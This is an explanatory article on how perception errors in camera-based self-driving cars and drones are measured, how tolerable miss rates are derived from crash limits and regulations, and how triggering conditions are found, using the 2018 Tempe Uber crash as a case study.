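# Measuring and limiting the failures of computer vision in self-driving cars and drones

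## What a learned vision system does and how it can fail

Self-driving cars and autonomous drones move according to a description of their surroundings that software computes from sensor data several times a second. Engineers call this software *perception*. When the sensor is a camera, perception nearly always includes a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the network on labelled example images instead of writing rules for it. Planning and control software then uses the description to determine when to brake, accelerate or steer. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Luca Carlone of MIT says that control rests on well-established technology but acts on perception results that nobody guarantees to be correct.

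Learned vision systems sometimes miss an object, misjudge its position or report one that does not exist. Training reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. Before calling a vehicle safe, a developer or regulator therefore has to find out how often the errors occur and what their consequences are.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018 a test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving software, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*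 (2019).

The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software gave each detected object a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other"). It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as standing still.

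| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the left lane |
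| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to pass on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; passing no longer possible; software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; hold ends, alert sounds, software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Operator turns the steering wheel |

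The system detected the woman early, from about 350 feet (107 m) away, but for the next four seconds it kept predicting that she would be outside the car's path. Her sideways movement would have shown that she was crossing, but the system discarded the record of that movement each time it changed her classification.

The delay in braking had a separate cause. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could increase at 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when this second began. If the collision was still unavoidable afterwards, the software slowed the car gradually and did not brake hard to soften the impact. The suppression appears to have done less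 harm than the late prediction. At 5 m/s³ the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Immediate braking within Uber's limits would have slowed the car from 43 mph to roughly 35 mph at impact, compared with the 39 mph at which it struck her.

Uber's perception system failed by never classing the woman as a pedestrian and by repeatedly changing its classification of her. The recorded classes came from radar and lidar, and she becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, so the Tempe crash is evidence about perception in general but weak evidence about camera networks. Two other failures were design decisions in tracking and prediction. The system discarded her earlier positions, and it had no crossing goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Uber later replayed the sensor data through software from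 September 2018 that kept the positions. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said that this version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version also contained other changes, so the replay cannot show how much the tracking repair alone helped.

Two other safeguards were missing. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brake module had no way to rank conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped in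 time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

Uber permitted automated driving in Tempe on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph, day and night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. These conditions are the system's *operational design domain*, meaning the roads or airspace, weather, light and speeds in which it is meant to work. The crash happened inside this domain. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

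### From image to brake

Consider two tasks: a car must brake for a pedestrian, and a drone must avoid another aircraft. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, calculate how far ahead the car has to find the pedestrian:

d = dₛ + dᵥ + v²/(2μg) + v·t

Here dₛ is a margin of 2 m, dᵥ is the 4 m from the rear axle to the front of the car, v is the speed, μ is the friction coefficient, g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the processing time. On a slippery road (μ = 0.3) with t = 0.4 s, a car at 30 km/h needs 22 m, with the last two terms rounded up to whole metres. At the Tempe car's 45 mph, the same formula gives 84 m.

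A pedestrian 22 m away is about 190 pixels tall in the street images that Feifel and colleagues used. The drone has to detect an aircraft while it is much smaller in the image. Suppose, for illustration, that the drone flies at 20 m/s towards a light aircraft approaching at 50 m/s and needs 20 seconds to get clear. It must then detect the aircraft at 1,400 m, where an 11 m wingspan covers about 30 pixels of a camera that spreads 4,000 pixels over 60 degrees. An aircraft on a straight collision course also hardly moves across the image, which removes one of the cues that would make it stand out.

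The image goes to a detector. *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Hu, 2020) describes a common detector called Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN proposes regions that may contain an object, and for each region it computes a rectangular box and a score for every class it has learned. Neighbouring regions often produce several boxes for one object, so a further step removes overlapping duplicates. The software then discards every box with a score below a *confidence threshold*. The scores run from 0 to 1 and look like probabilities, but boxes with a score of 0.9 are not necessarily correct 90% of the time.

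A tracker joins the surviving boxes from frame to frame and estimates how each object moves. Trackers usually wait for several detections before they confirm an object. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes this logic for a sign detector, which confirms a sign once the number of images with a hit reaches a set minimum. Suppose the rule requires three hits in five images and the detector misses the object in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of no confirmation is

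10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or just under 1%. Independence is a generous assumption. Glare that hides the object in one image will probably hide it in the next, and if all five images succeed or fail together, the chance is back at 10%.

Trackers also keep track of an object when the detector briefly misses it. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. The crash happens because the misses are clustered, which a per-image miss rate would not show.

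Planning is the last stage. Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, built a simple planner on a golf cart. Radar finds an obstacle and a camera check confirms it. The cart brakes if the obstacle is between 3 and 25 m away and the time to collision, minus one second, is under 2.5 seconds. Time to collision is distance divided by closing speed, so an error in either directly affects the braking decision.

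### The types of error

A *missed detection* is a real object that the system does not report, or reports too late to act on. A *false detection* is a reported object that is not there. *Position error* is the distance between where an object is and where the system places it. It matters a lot for a drone with one camera, which must infer range indirectly. A *wrong class* can be harmless, as when a car brakes equally well for a pedestrian and a cyclist, or it can make the system predict the wrong path for the object, as in Tempe. *Delay* is the time between the light reaching the camera and the result reaching the planner. The car in the 30 km/h example travels 3.3 m during 0.4 seconds of processing.

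Test results depend on how the evaluator matches boxes to objects. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that the reported and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Feifel and colleagues count a pedestrian as found if this ratio exceeds 0.5. A box that scores 0.4 therefore counts as both a missed pedestrian and a false detection, although a car might well have braked correctly for it. So they separate false detections that sit on a pedestrian but have the wrong size from those that lie close by. The rest, which they call ghost detections, are unrelated to any pedestrian and are the ones likely to stop a car on an empty road.

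### What the threshold trades

Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more weak detections, both real and false. Akula and colleagues measured this trade-off on 317 labelled image regions, 159 with an obstacle and 158 without. Their camera check is an edge filter with no learned component. Its score is the share of pixels that lie on an edge, and a threshold acts on that score exactly as it does on a network's. In the table, the counts at thresholds of 0.025 and 0.080 come from their paper, and the others are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

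| Threshold | Obstacles missed (of 159) | False confirmations (of 158) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0 | 143 |
| 0.025 | 1 | 80 |
| 0.050 | 28 | 27 |
| 0.080 | 29 | 24 |
| 0.100 | 34 | 24 |
| 0.150 | 85 | 5 |

Of the two settings Akula and colleagues examined closely, 0.080 has the better overall accuracy but misses 29 obstacles. They chose 0.025. The cart braked in all 33 staged tests with a threat, but also in all three tests without one. Neither the three tests nor the labelled images give a false-alarm rate for ordinary driving, because three tests are very few and the researchers picked the images to cover a range of edge densities. Still, it is clear enough that catching more obstacles brings more false alarms. Uber's one-second suppression was an attempt to cope with the same problem at a later stage of the system.

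The trade-off between misses and false alarms also changes with the surroundings. In the evening, street lights and reflections created extra edges, and at the same threshold about three in four confirmations were false. Learned detectors can instead miss more objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a detector whose developers had tuned its thresholds on familiar data. On a different set of road images, most of its errors were missed objects. A threshold that meets a target miss rate in one set of conditions may therefore not meet it in another.

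### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Two standards cover different causes of these errors. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers malfunctions. As Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) summarise its terms in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a *fault* is an abnormal condition that may produce an *error*, a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. An error may lead to a *failure*, the loss of an intended behaviour.

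Dead pixels and a damaged lens are hardware faults. A programming error is a fault in the software as written, such as a memory leak that makes the detector run slower and slower. The cause is not always clear from the symptoms. Hu, at General Motors, encountered frozen images and missing data during development. Either a communication problem or a crash in memory can leave a network processing an empty image.

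A *functional insufficiency* is a limit of the design or the trained model that can cause a hazard even though nothing is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers two forms, a specification that leaves something out and an implementation that performs too poorly. Either can have no effect until a triggering condition, such as glare, occurs. The Tempe car had both, since its specification left out pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk and its classifier performed too poorly to recognise one. The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

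The line between the categories is partly a convention. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but separates them because they need different countermeasures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that developers must now keep two frameworks consistent, and that ISO 26262 offers no evident way to validate a safety concept when the sensors are noisy. The separation does prevent developers from inferring that a perception module is safe because it needs only ordinary quality management under ISO 26262. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that such a module can still fail to identify objects and create a hazard, with no fault in hardware or software.

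### Why a trained model resists line-by-line checking

Developers of conventional safety software break each requirement into smaller ones until each corresponds to a few lines of code that they can review and test. This works for the golf cart's braking rule because each condition can become one comparison in the program. A neural network's code consists of general arithmetic that would run unchanged if the network detected cats. The network detects pedestrians because of millions of numbers set in training, and no identifiable group of them implements "report a person pushing a bicycle". A reviewer can confirm that every multiplication is right and still not know whether the detector will find such a person. Aviation's software standards also rely on tracing requirements to code, so they leave a gap in certification for learned components.

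Nobody can define in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, so a collection of examples has to serve as the specification. Hu identifies two reasons why a network trained this way still makes errors. First, the collection is finite and omits cases that the vehicle will meet. Second, training minimises the *average* error over the collection, so a network can score very well while still getting some of the training images wrong. Forcing it to get every training image right tends to make it worse on new ones.

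Traceable code does not prevent perception errors either. Anyone can follow the golf cart's edge filter from start to finish, yet it confirmed 80 obstacles that were not there. Reading the program explains those errors after they occur, but finding out how many there are requires measurement.

### What has to be measured

Anyone who claims that the vehicle is safe needs to know how often perception errors occur, how large they are, and how they affect the vehicle. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois works on linking the size of the errors to their effect. Quanta Magazine illustrates the idea with a faulty speedometer, which is still usable if its error has a known bound. A driver who knows that it is never off by more than 5 mph can avoid speeding by staying 5 mph below the limit.

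For the braking car, the relevant failure rate is the share of pedestrian encounters in which no usable detection arrives before the 22 m mark. A position error of 2 m would use up the entire safety margin in the formula. A further half-second of delay means the car travels another 4.2 m before braking. Even if the margin covers 2 m of that, the car hits the pedestrian at about 13 km/h (ignoring the rounding in the 22 m). For the drone, the same delay uses 35 m of the 1,400 m available, which is probably acceptable. It is far more dangerous for the drone if the network fails to pick out 30 pixels against a bright sky until the aircraft is close. A false detection can also endanger the drone, since it may turn to avoid an aircraft that isn't there and enter the path of real traffic.

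## Deciding what counts as a failure and how many are tolerable

Developers usually report a detector's accuracy as an average over a benchmark, a shared collection of labelled images. *Precision* is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and *recall* is the share of real objects that the detector finds. The most common summary, mean average precision, averages precision over the levels of recall that a detector reaches as its confidence threshold falls, then averages the results over the classes. Within a class, every labelled object has the same weight, so a pedestrian on a distant pavement counts as much as a child in the lane. A class made up mostly of parked cars can also count as much as the class of pedestrians.

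Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, give an example from KITTI, a set of recordings from German roads. A detector finds five of the nine objects in a scene and reports nothing that isn't there, so its precision is 100% and its recall 55.6%. One of the four objects it misses is a cyclist on a collision course. Both figures would be the same if it had found the cyclist and missed a harmless car instead. (The researchers raised the speeds in the recording to create the collision course.)

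### Frames, objects and encounters

An evaluator can count misses by frame (a single camera image), by object or by encounter. An *encounter* is one continuous episode in which the vehicle must perceive a given object to stay safe. Suppose that 100 pedestrians each stay in view for five seconds, the camera takes ten images a second, and the car can stop only if it detects the pedestrian within the first 2.5 seconds. Each detector in the table misses the pedestrian in 500 of the 5,000 images.

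| What the detector misses | Frames missed | Pedestrians never found | Encounters failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five scattered frames of every pedestrian | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten pedestrians, in every frame | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Twenty pedestrians, for the first 2.5 seconds | 10% | 0% | 20% |

All three detectors have the same score by frame count. By object count, the last detector scores the same as the first, although the last would hit 20 people. Frame counts also give long episodes too much weight. A car that waits behind a bus for a minute collects 600 correct frames, the same number that 12 of these pedestrians provide.

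Counting by encounter requires a deadline, which depends on the road surface as well as the camera. The car in the earlier braking example needed 22 m on a slippery road. On a dry road (μ = 0.7), the same formula gives 16 m, so a detection at 18 m counts as a success on the dry road but a failure on the slippery one.

The evaluator also has to define a usable detection. The Tempe car's early detection would be a success in a simple count, but a failure if the definition required the right direction of travel. The drawback of counting by encounter is a smaller sample, since the 5,000 frames above contain only 100 encounters.

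### Weighting errors by danger

Volk and colleagues try to put the danger of each error into a single score between 0 and 1. They start with ordinary detection quality:

S_D = (MODA + MODP)/2

MODA is one minus the ratio of misses and false detections to real objects. MODP is the average overlap (intersection over union) between matched boxes and the true ones, and the researchers lower it further when a nearby object's box fits badly. They add a similar score for systems that track objects.

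Next they look for dangerous misses. They predict the positions of the vehicle and every real object over the vehicle's braking time plus 10%. If a missed object comes closer than a safety distance, they estimate the speed and type of the possible collision and multiply the frame's score by a factor of 0.9 for a collision with almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for a risk of serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. When a frame has several dangerous misses, the worst one sets the factor. The missed cyclist reduces the KITTI score to 0. A last factor penalises slow detection. It starts to fall when an object has been inside the safety distance for 0.1 seconds and reaches 0 at the vehicle's braking time.

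The researchers scored three detectors on KITTI and on simulated roads, all without rain or snow.

| Detector | KITTI: mean average precision | KITTI: safety score | Motorway: recall | Motorway: safety score | Rural: recall | Rural: safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

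On KITTI, Faster R-CNN clearly beats YOLOv3 on mean average precision but falls slightly behind it on safety. On the motorway, RRC finds only 4% of the objects but still gets the best safety score because, according to Volk and colleagues, it found the most objects that mattered for a collision. The rural scene has only two objects, one of them too far away to matter, so a detector with 14% recall can score 0.79, which counts as "very good" on their scale.

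These results show that the score measures something different from benchmark accuracy, but not that it predicts crashes, because no vehicle drove on the detectors' output. The researchers chose the severity factors themselves, and a score of 0.79 does not correspond to any number of crashes per hour. Averaging can also hide a dangerous failure. If a scenario's score is the mean of its frame scores, ten frames at 0 among 290 frames at 0.9 give 0.87, which is "excellent" on the same scale, even if the vehicle hits someone during those ten frames. And only missed objects receive a severity factor, so the score penalizes a ghost detection that would cause an emergency stop on a motorway no more than one beside the road.

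Planner-centred metrics replace the hand-picked weights with the vehicle's own planning software. The evaluator runs the planner twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and measures how much the two plans differ. A missed parked car behind a wall adds no penalty because the plan stays the same. The plan does change if the detector misses a child in the lane, so that the vehicle keeps driving instead of stopping, or reports an object in the lane that isn't there, so that it stops unnecessarily.

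This approach relies on the planner, which may also be wrong. Uber's software did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so recognising the woman correctly might have changed its plan very little. The metric would then have rated the misclassification as harmless. A simple distance between plans also gives needless braking and a failure to brake the same score if both errors change the plan by the same amount. Comparing plans at one moment does not show whether the vehicle would recover a second later.

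Both kinds of metric help a developer choose between detectors or find the worst frames in a large test set. To set a tolerable number of misses, the developer must also know how misses relate to crashes.

### From a crash rate to a miss rate

For one type of encounter, the link is a product of three factors:

accident rate = encounters per hour × probability of a miss per encounter × probability that a miss causes serious harm

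Take an illustrative limit of 10⁻⁷ serious crashes per hour, or one in ten million hours. Suppose the car meets a pedestrian for whom it must brake once in 100 hours (10⁻² per hour), and one miss in ten causes serious harm, because in the other nine the pedestrian steps back or the car detects them late and still swerves or slows enough. The permitted miss probability is

10⁻⁷ / (10⁻² × 0.1) = 10⁻⁴,

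or one encounter in 10,000. None of these inputs is a measurement, and the answer moves a long way when they change.

| Change to the example | Crash limit per hour | Encounters per hour | Probability of harm | Permitted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻² | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Busy city | 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 0.1 | 1 in 1 million |
| Faster road | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻² | 0.5 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Missed pedestrians get a tenth of the limit | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻² | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
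| All three changes | 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 50 million |

The permitted failure rate applies to the whole perception system. If radar detects nine of every ten pedestrians, the camera alone can miss ten times as many as the whole system is allowed to, but only if radar does equally well in the situations where the camera fails.

The first and last factors depend on what the developer calls an encounter. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) treats every braking of at least 2 m/s² in a set of human driving data as a response to a hazard. In its model, a car driving fast between intersections starts to brake at a rate of about 171 times an hour. Combining that figure with a harm probability of 0.1 would permit one miss in about 170 million encounters, which is unreasonably strict because most of those brakings were routine and a late response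 would have done no damage. If a developer defines encounters broadly, the calculation needs a correspondingly small probability of harm.

Popov and colleagues use their model to calculate how misses lead to accidents. The simulated car moves between eight states, which combine speed (fast or slow), location (at or between intersections) and braking (on or off). When a hazard appears, the car may detect it in time, overlook it or detect it late. With a miss probability of 10⁻³ in all braking states and otherwise perfect driving, the probability of a serious accident over 9,100 hours is 10⁻³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Lowering the miss probability to 10⁻⁴ cuts the accident probability by a factor of ten.

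That is close to the limit in the worked example, even though the car misses ten times as many hazards, but the similarity does not justify relaxing the target. At roughly 100 hazards an hour, the result implies that only about one missed hazard in a million ends in a serious accident. This part of the model assumes that the car eventually notices every hazard and never crashes before it does. Popov and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to measure accurately how often hazards turn into accidents, and they vary such rates to see how much the result changes. The probability of harm is probably the least reliable number in any such calculation.

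In the model, the same miss probability leads to serious accidents most often in fast driving between intersections, so a single target for all conditions would misdirect effort. Developers also need to leave part of the limit for failures of the driving software. With perfect perception and a software failure rate of 10⁻⁵ in every braking state, the probability of a serious accident over 9,100 hours was 0.012. That is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 13 times the limit in the example.

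### Limits in European road rules

A vehicle's *acceptance criterion* is the level of risk that the finished vehicle may not exceed. The *validation target* is the amount and result of testing that would show, at a stated confidence, that the vehicle meets this criterion. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, leaves manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them. A footnote offers a figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU.

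At an average speed of 50 km/h, this is two deaths per billion kilometres. The regulation calls the figure "indicative" and lets manufacturers use other metrics if they demonstrate that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended other parts of the regulation in March 2026 but did not change the footnote.

This number is a rate of deaths, while the worked example uses serious crashes, so anyone who puts it into the formula has to check the units. If one serious crash in ten killed one person, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would correspond to 10⁻⁶ serious crashes per hour, and the permitted miss probability would rise to 10⁻³. Popov and colleagues cite 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour for average German drivers. This is a hundred times the EU figure, but it measures accidents rather than deaths.

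The 2022 regulation also contains requirements with no tolerated failure rate. In town and on rural roads, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. The 2026 amendment is stricter for automated parking at speeds up to 30 km/h, where the vehicle must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. A requirement like this rules out a car that fails consistently in a known situation, but it cannot replace a limit on the failure rate. A car that misses one pedestrian in 100, far too many for the worked example, would still pass ten independent tests about 90% of the time.

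### Risk ratios for drones

Drone rules usually express the benefit of an avoidance system as a *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = collision risk with the system / collision risk without it

Collisions are rare, so engineers normally simulate encounters and count near-collisions, commonly defined in aviation as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They draw many encounters from a model of the local air traffic and run each one twice, with the avoidance system off and on. Suppose 10,000 encounters produce 500 near-collisions with the system off. With it on, 60 of these remain, and the drone's manoeuvres cause 15 new ones in encounters that would have ended safely. The risk ratio is (60 + 15)/500 = 0.15. Leaving out the 15 new cases would give 0.12 and hide the harm from false detections and bad turns.

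JARUS (2019), a group of aviation authorities that drafts common rules for drones, sets limits on this ratio in Annex D of its risk assessment method, SORA. The limits apply to drones flown beyond the pilot's sight and depend on the collision risk that remains after planning measures such as route choice.

| Remaining air risk | Highest permitted risk ratio | Share of aircraft the system should detect in time |
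|---|---|---|
| ARC-b (low requirement) | 0.66 | About 50% |
| ARC-c (medium requirement) | 0.33 | About 90% |
| ARC-d (high requirement) | 0.1 | As set by an industry standard |

JARUS counts detections at the last point from which the drone can still avoid the other aircraft, so this is an encounter measure. That point was 1,400 m away for the drone in the earlier example. ASTM F3442, an industry standard for the avoidance systems of smaller drones, also sets its requirements as ratios of this kind.

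If the drone's camera detects a share d of aircraft in time, and the drone avoids a share a of those and causes no new conflicts, the risk ratio is 1 − d × a. At the medium level, with d = 0.9, the drone has to avoid at least 74% of the aircraft it detects. To reach 0.1 with a = 0.98, the camera must detect about 92% in time. These targets are far looser than one miss in 10,000 because the ratio applies to encounters that would mostly end safely anyway, and route planning has already removed part of the risk.

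The ratio is relative, so it does not give the number of collisions. A drone with a ratio of 0.1 in crowded airspace can have more collisions per hour than one with a ratio of 0.66 over empty country. JARUS therefore requires a lower ratio where more risk remains. According to the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, the method aims to ensure that drones pose no more risk to uninvolved people and aircraft than crewed aviation does.

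### The dispute over the standard

A standard that requires a self-driving car to be as safe as a human driver has to specify which human drivers. Crash statistics include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose, for illustration, that these drivers account for 10% of driving hours and 40% of deaths. The other drivers then have a death rate two-thirds of the average, and a self-driving car that matches the average is 1.5 times as dangerous as they are. The comparison also has to cover similar roads and weather. A robotaxi that works only on dry city streets will look safer than it is when compared with national figures that include icy country roads.

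The first global rules for fully automated vehicles require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the rules were adopted on 24 June 2026 and enter into force in January 2027. The January draft required the system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful driver, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance figure and relied on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. A manufacturer therefore still has to define "competent and careful" as a number and justify that number.

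Delaying a system that is safer than human drivers on average leads to avoidable deaths, which is a serious argument for accepting any such system. If a fleet would cause 20% fewer deaths than the drivers it replaces, people will die who would have lived if it is kept off the road until it is perfect. But this argument is based only on the total number of deaths and leaves out who bears the risk.

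Suppose wheelchair users make up 1% of the pedestrians for whom a car must brake. The car's perception system misses wheelchair users in one encounter in 200 and everyone else in about one in 20,000. The overall miss rate is then about 10⁻⁴, which meets the target in the worked example, but the system is about 100 times as likely to miss a wheelchair user as another pedestrian. The car could reduce total deaths and still be more dangerous to wheelchair users than a human driver.

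The same thing can happen in the air. JARUS warns that a drone that detects other aircraft only through their transponders, the radios that report an aircraft's position, gives no protection against aircraft without one. If 80% of the risk comes from aircraft with transponders, and the drone achieves a ratio of 0.05 against them but 0.9 against the rest, the combined ratio is 0.22. That meets the medium requirement, even though pilots without transponders get almost no benefit.

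"No unreasonable risk" could deal with this objection, depending on how "unreasonable" is defined. In ordinary language, it is unreasonable to leave a known and fixable danger in place, however good the average. The missing crossing goal in Uber's software would probably count as such a danger. The EU's 2022 regulation defines unreasonable risk more narrowly, as an *overall* level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. By that definition alone, a car that endangers wheelchair users could pass if it protects enough other people. The regulation's pedestrian tests partly address this problem, and it lists wheelchair users among the road users that a vehicle may have to detect, but it sets no separate limit on the risk to them.

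An overall limit on failures is necessary, but it doesn't protect minorities unless the developer also sets limits for the groups and conditions where the system is most likely to fail. Checking these extra limits takes a lot of data. If wheelchair users make up 1% of encounters, a developer has to record about 100 encounters in ordinary operation to get one with a wheelchair user, and the permitted miss rate for that group is no higher than for anyone else.

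## Finding the conditions that make the vision system fail

Before developers can set separate limits for the most dangerous conditions, they have to find them. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance that turns a weakness of the system into hazardous behaviour, such as the person crossing away from a crosswalk in Tempe. Test drives reveal common triggering conditions quickly but rare ones very slowly, so developers also search for them systematically. They divide the operational design domain into conditions, list what could spoil the image in each, and test those possibilities.

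For the braking car, the first step might be to list road type, speed, time of day, weather, road surface and the kinds of people who cross. The drone needs a different list, which includes the position of the sun, the type of aircraft and the background behind it (clear sky, cloud or ground). *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) recommends labelling test data with attributes such as time and weather. The developer can then calculate misses and false detections for each condition instead of averaging over all of them.

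### Guide-word questions

Chemical engineers have long used hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) to find out how a plant could go wrong. They combine each parameter of the plant, such as the pressure in a pipe, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". Then they ask what each combination would mean and what harm it could do. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this method to computer vision.

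The researchers treat vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets objects and reaches a camera, and an algorithm processes the result. A hazard is anything that causes information to be lost on the way. They divided this path into seven locations: light sources, the medium, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. Pairing the locations' 52 parameters with 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. At least three of the researchers worked through each location and compared their answers. After a year they had 947 entries, more than the number of combinations because some combinations have several meanings.

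In the table below, the fog and algorithm rows are extra illustrations. The others are simplified entries from the checklist.

| Location | Parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Intensity | More | The source shines more strongly than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Medium | Particles | More | The air contains more fog droplets than expected | Distant objects fade into the background |
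| Object | Reflectance | As well as | The object has both shiny and dull surfaces | Glare distorts recognition |
| Group of objects | Reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is closer than expected | The system takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
| Optics | Aperture | Where else | Reflections inside the lens project the aperture's outline | The system takes the outline for an object |
| Electronics | Exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Details are too dark to match |
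| Algorithm | Processing time | More | A crowded scene takes longer to process | The result arrives too late |

The checklist is strong on optical problems, but its seven locations don't include the training data. A developer therefore needs separate questions about cases that are missing from that data or labeled wrongly in it.

### From an entry to a test image

The first row, for example, is "light source, intensity, more". The developer first checks whether the row's meaning and consequence apply to the vehicle. They apply if the braking car's routes include an underpass, because a camera that has adjusted to the dark will receive too much light at the exit. The developer then checks the hazard and rewrites it for the task as "an overexposed pedestrian beyond an underpass is missed".

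A common image format stores brightness as a value from 0 to 255. Suppose a pedestrian's pale coat has the value 200 and the concrete behind it 180. If the camera collects 1.5 times as much light, the values should become 300 and 270, but the format stores both as 255. The edge between the coat and the concrete disappears, and no later processing of that image can restore it.

In the test scene, a pedestrian in a pale coat crosses pale concrete in sunlight as the car leaves an underpass at 30 km/h. On a dry road, the car has to detect the pedestrian while still at least 16 m away, so the developer needs two image sequences of the scene covering distances from about 30 m down to 16 m, one overexposed and one correctly exposed. If the detector finds the pedestrian in time only in the correctly exposed sequence, overexposure is the likely cause of the failure. The developer then adds the underpass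 to the list of triggering conditions, but one pair of sequences cannot show how often the car will fail there.

The developer can record the sequences at a real underpass or brighten existing images. *A framework for the automation of testing computer vision systems* (2021) distinguishes slight changes from severe ones, such as a distorted lens or a broken sensor. The system should give a similar answer after a slight change, but it has to handle a severe one as a fault. Artificial images need a separate check. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) warns that they can look realistic to a person and still differ so much from camera data that the test results are meaningless.

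Zendel and colleagues tested their checklist on stereo vision, which calculates distance from the differences between two cameras' images. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant and looked for them in three well-known test collections. KITTI, a collection of road recordings from Germany, contained 76 of the 289, or 26%. The other two collections, both recorded indoors, contained 57 and 34. Hazards from multiple light sources, the medium and the sensor were largely missing from all three.

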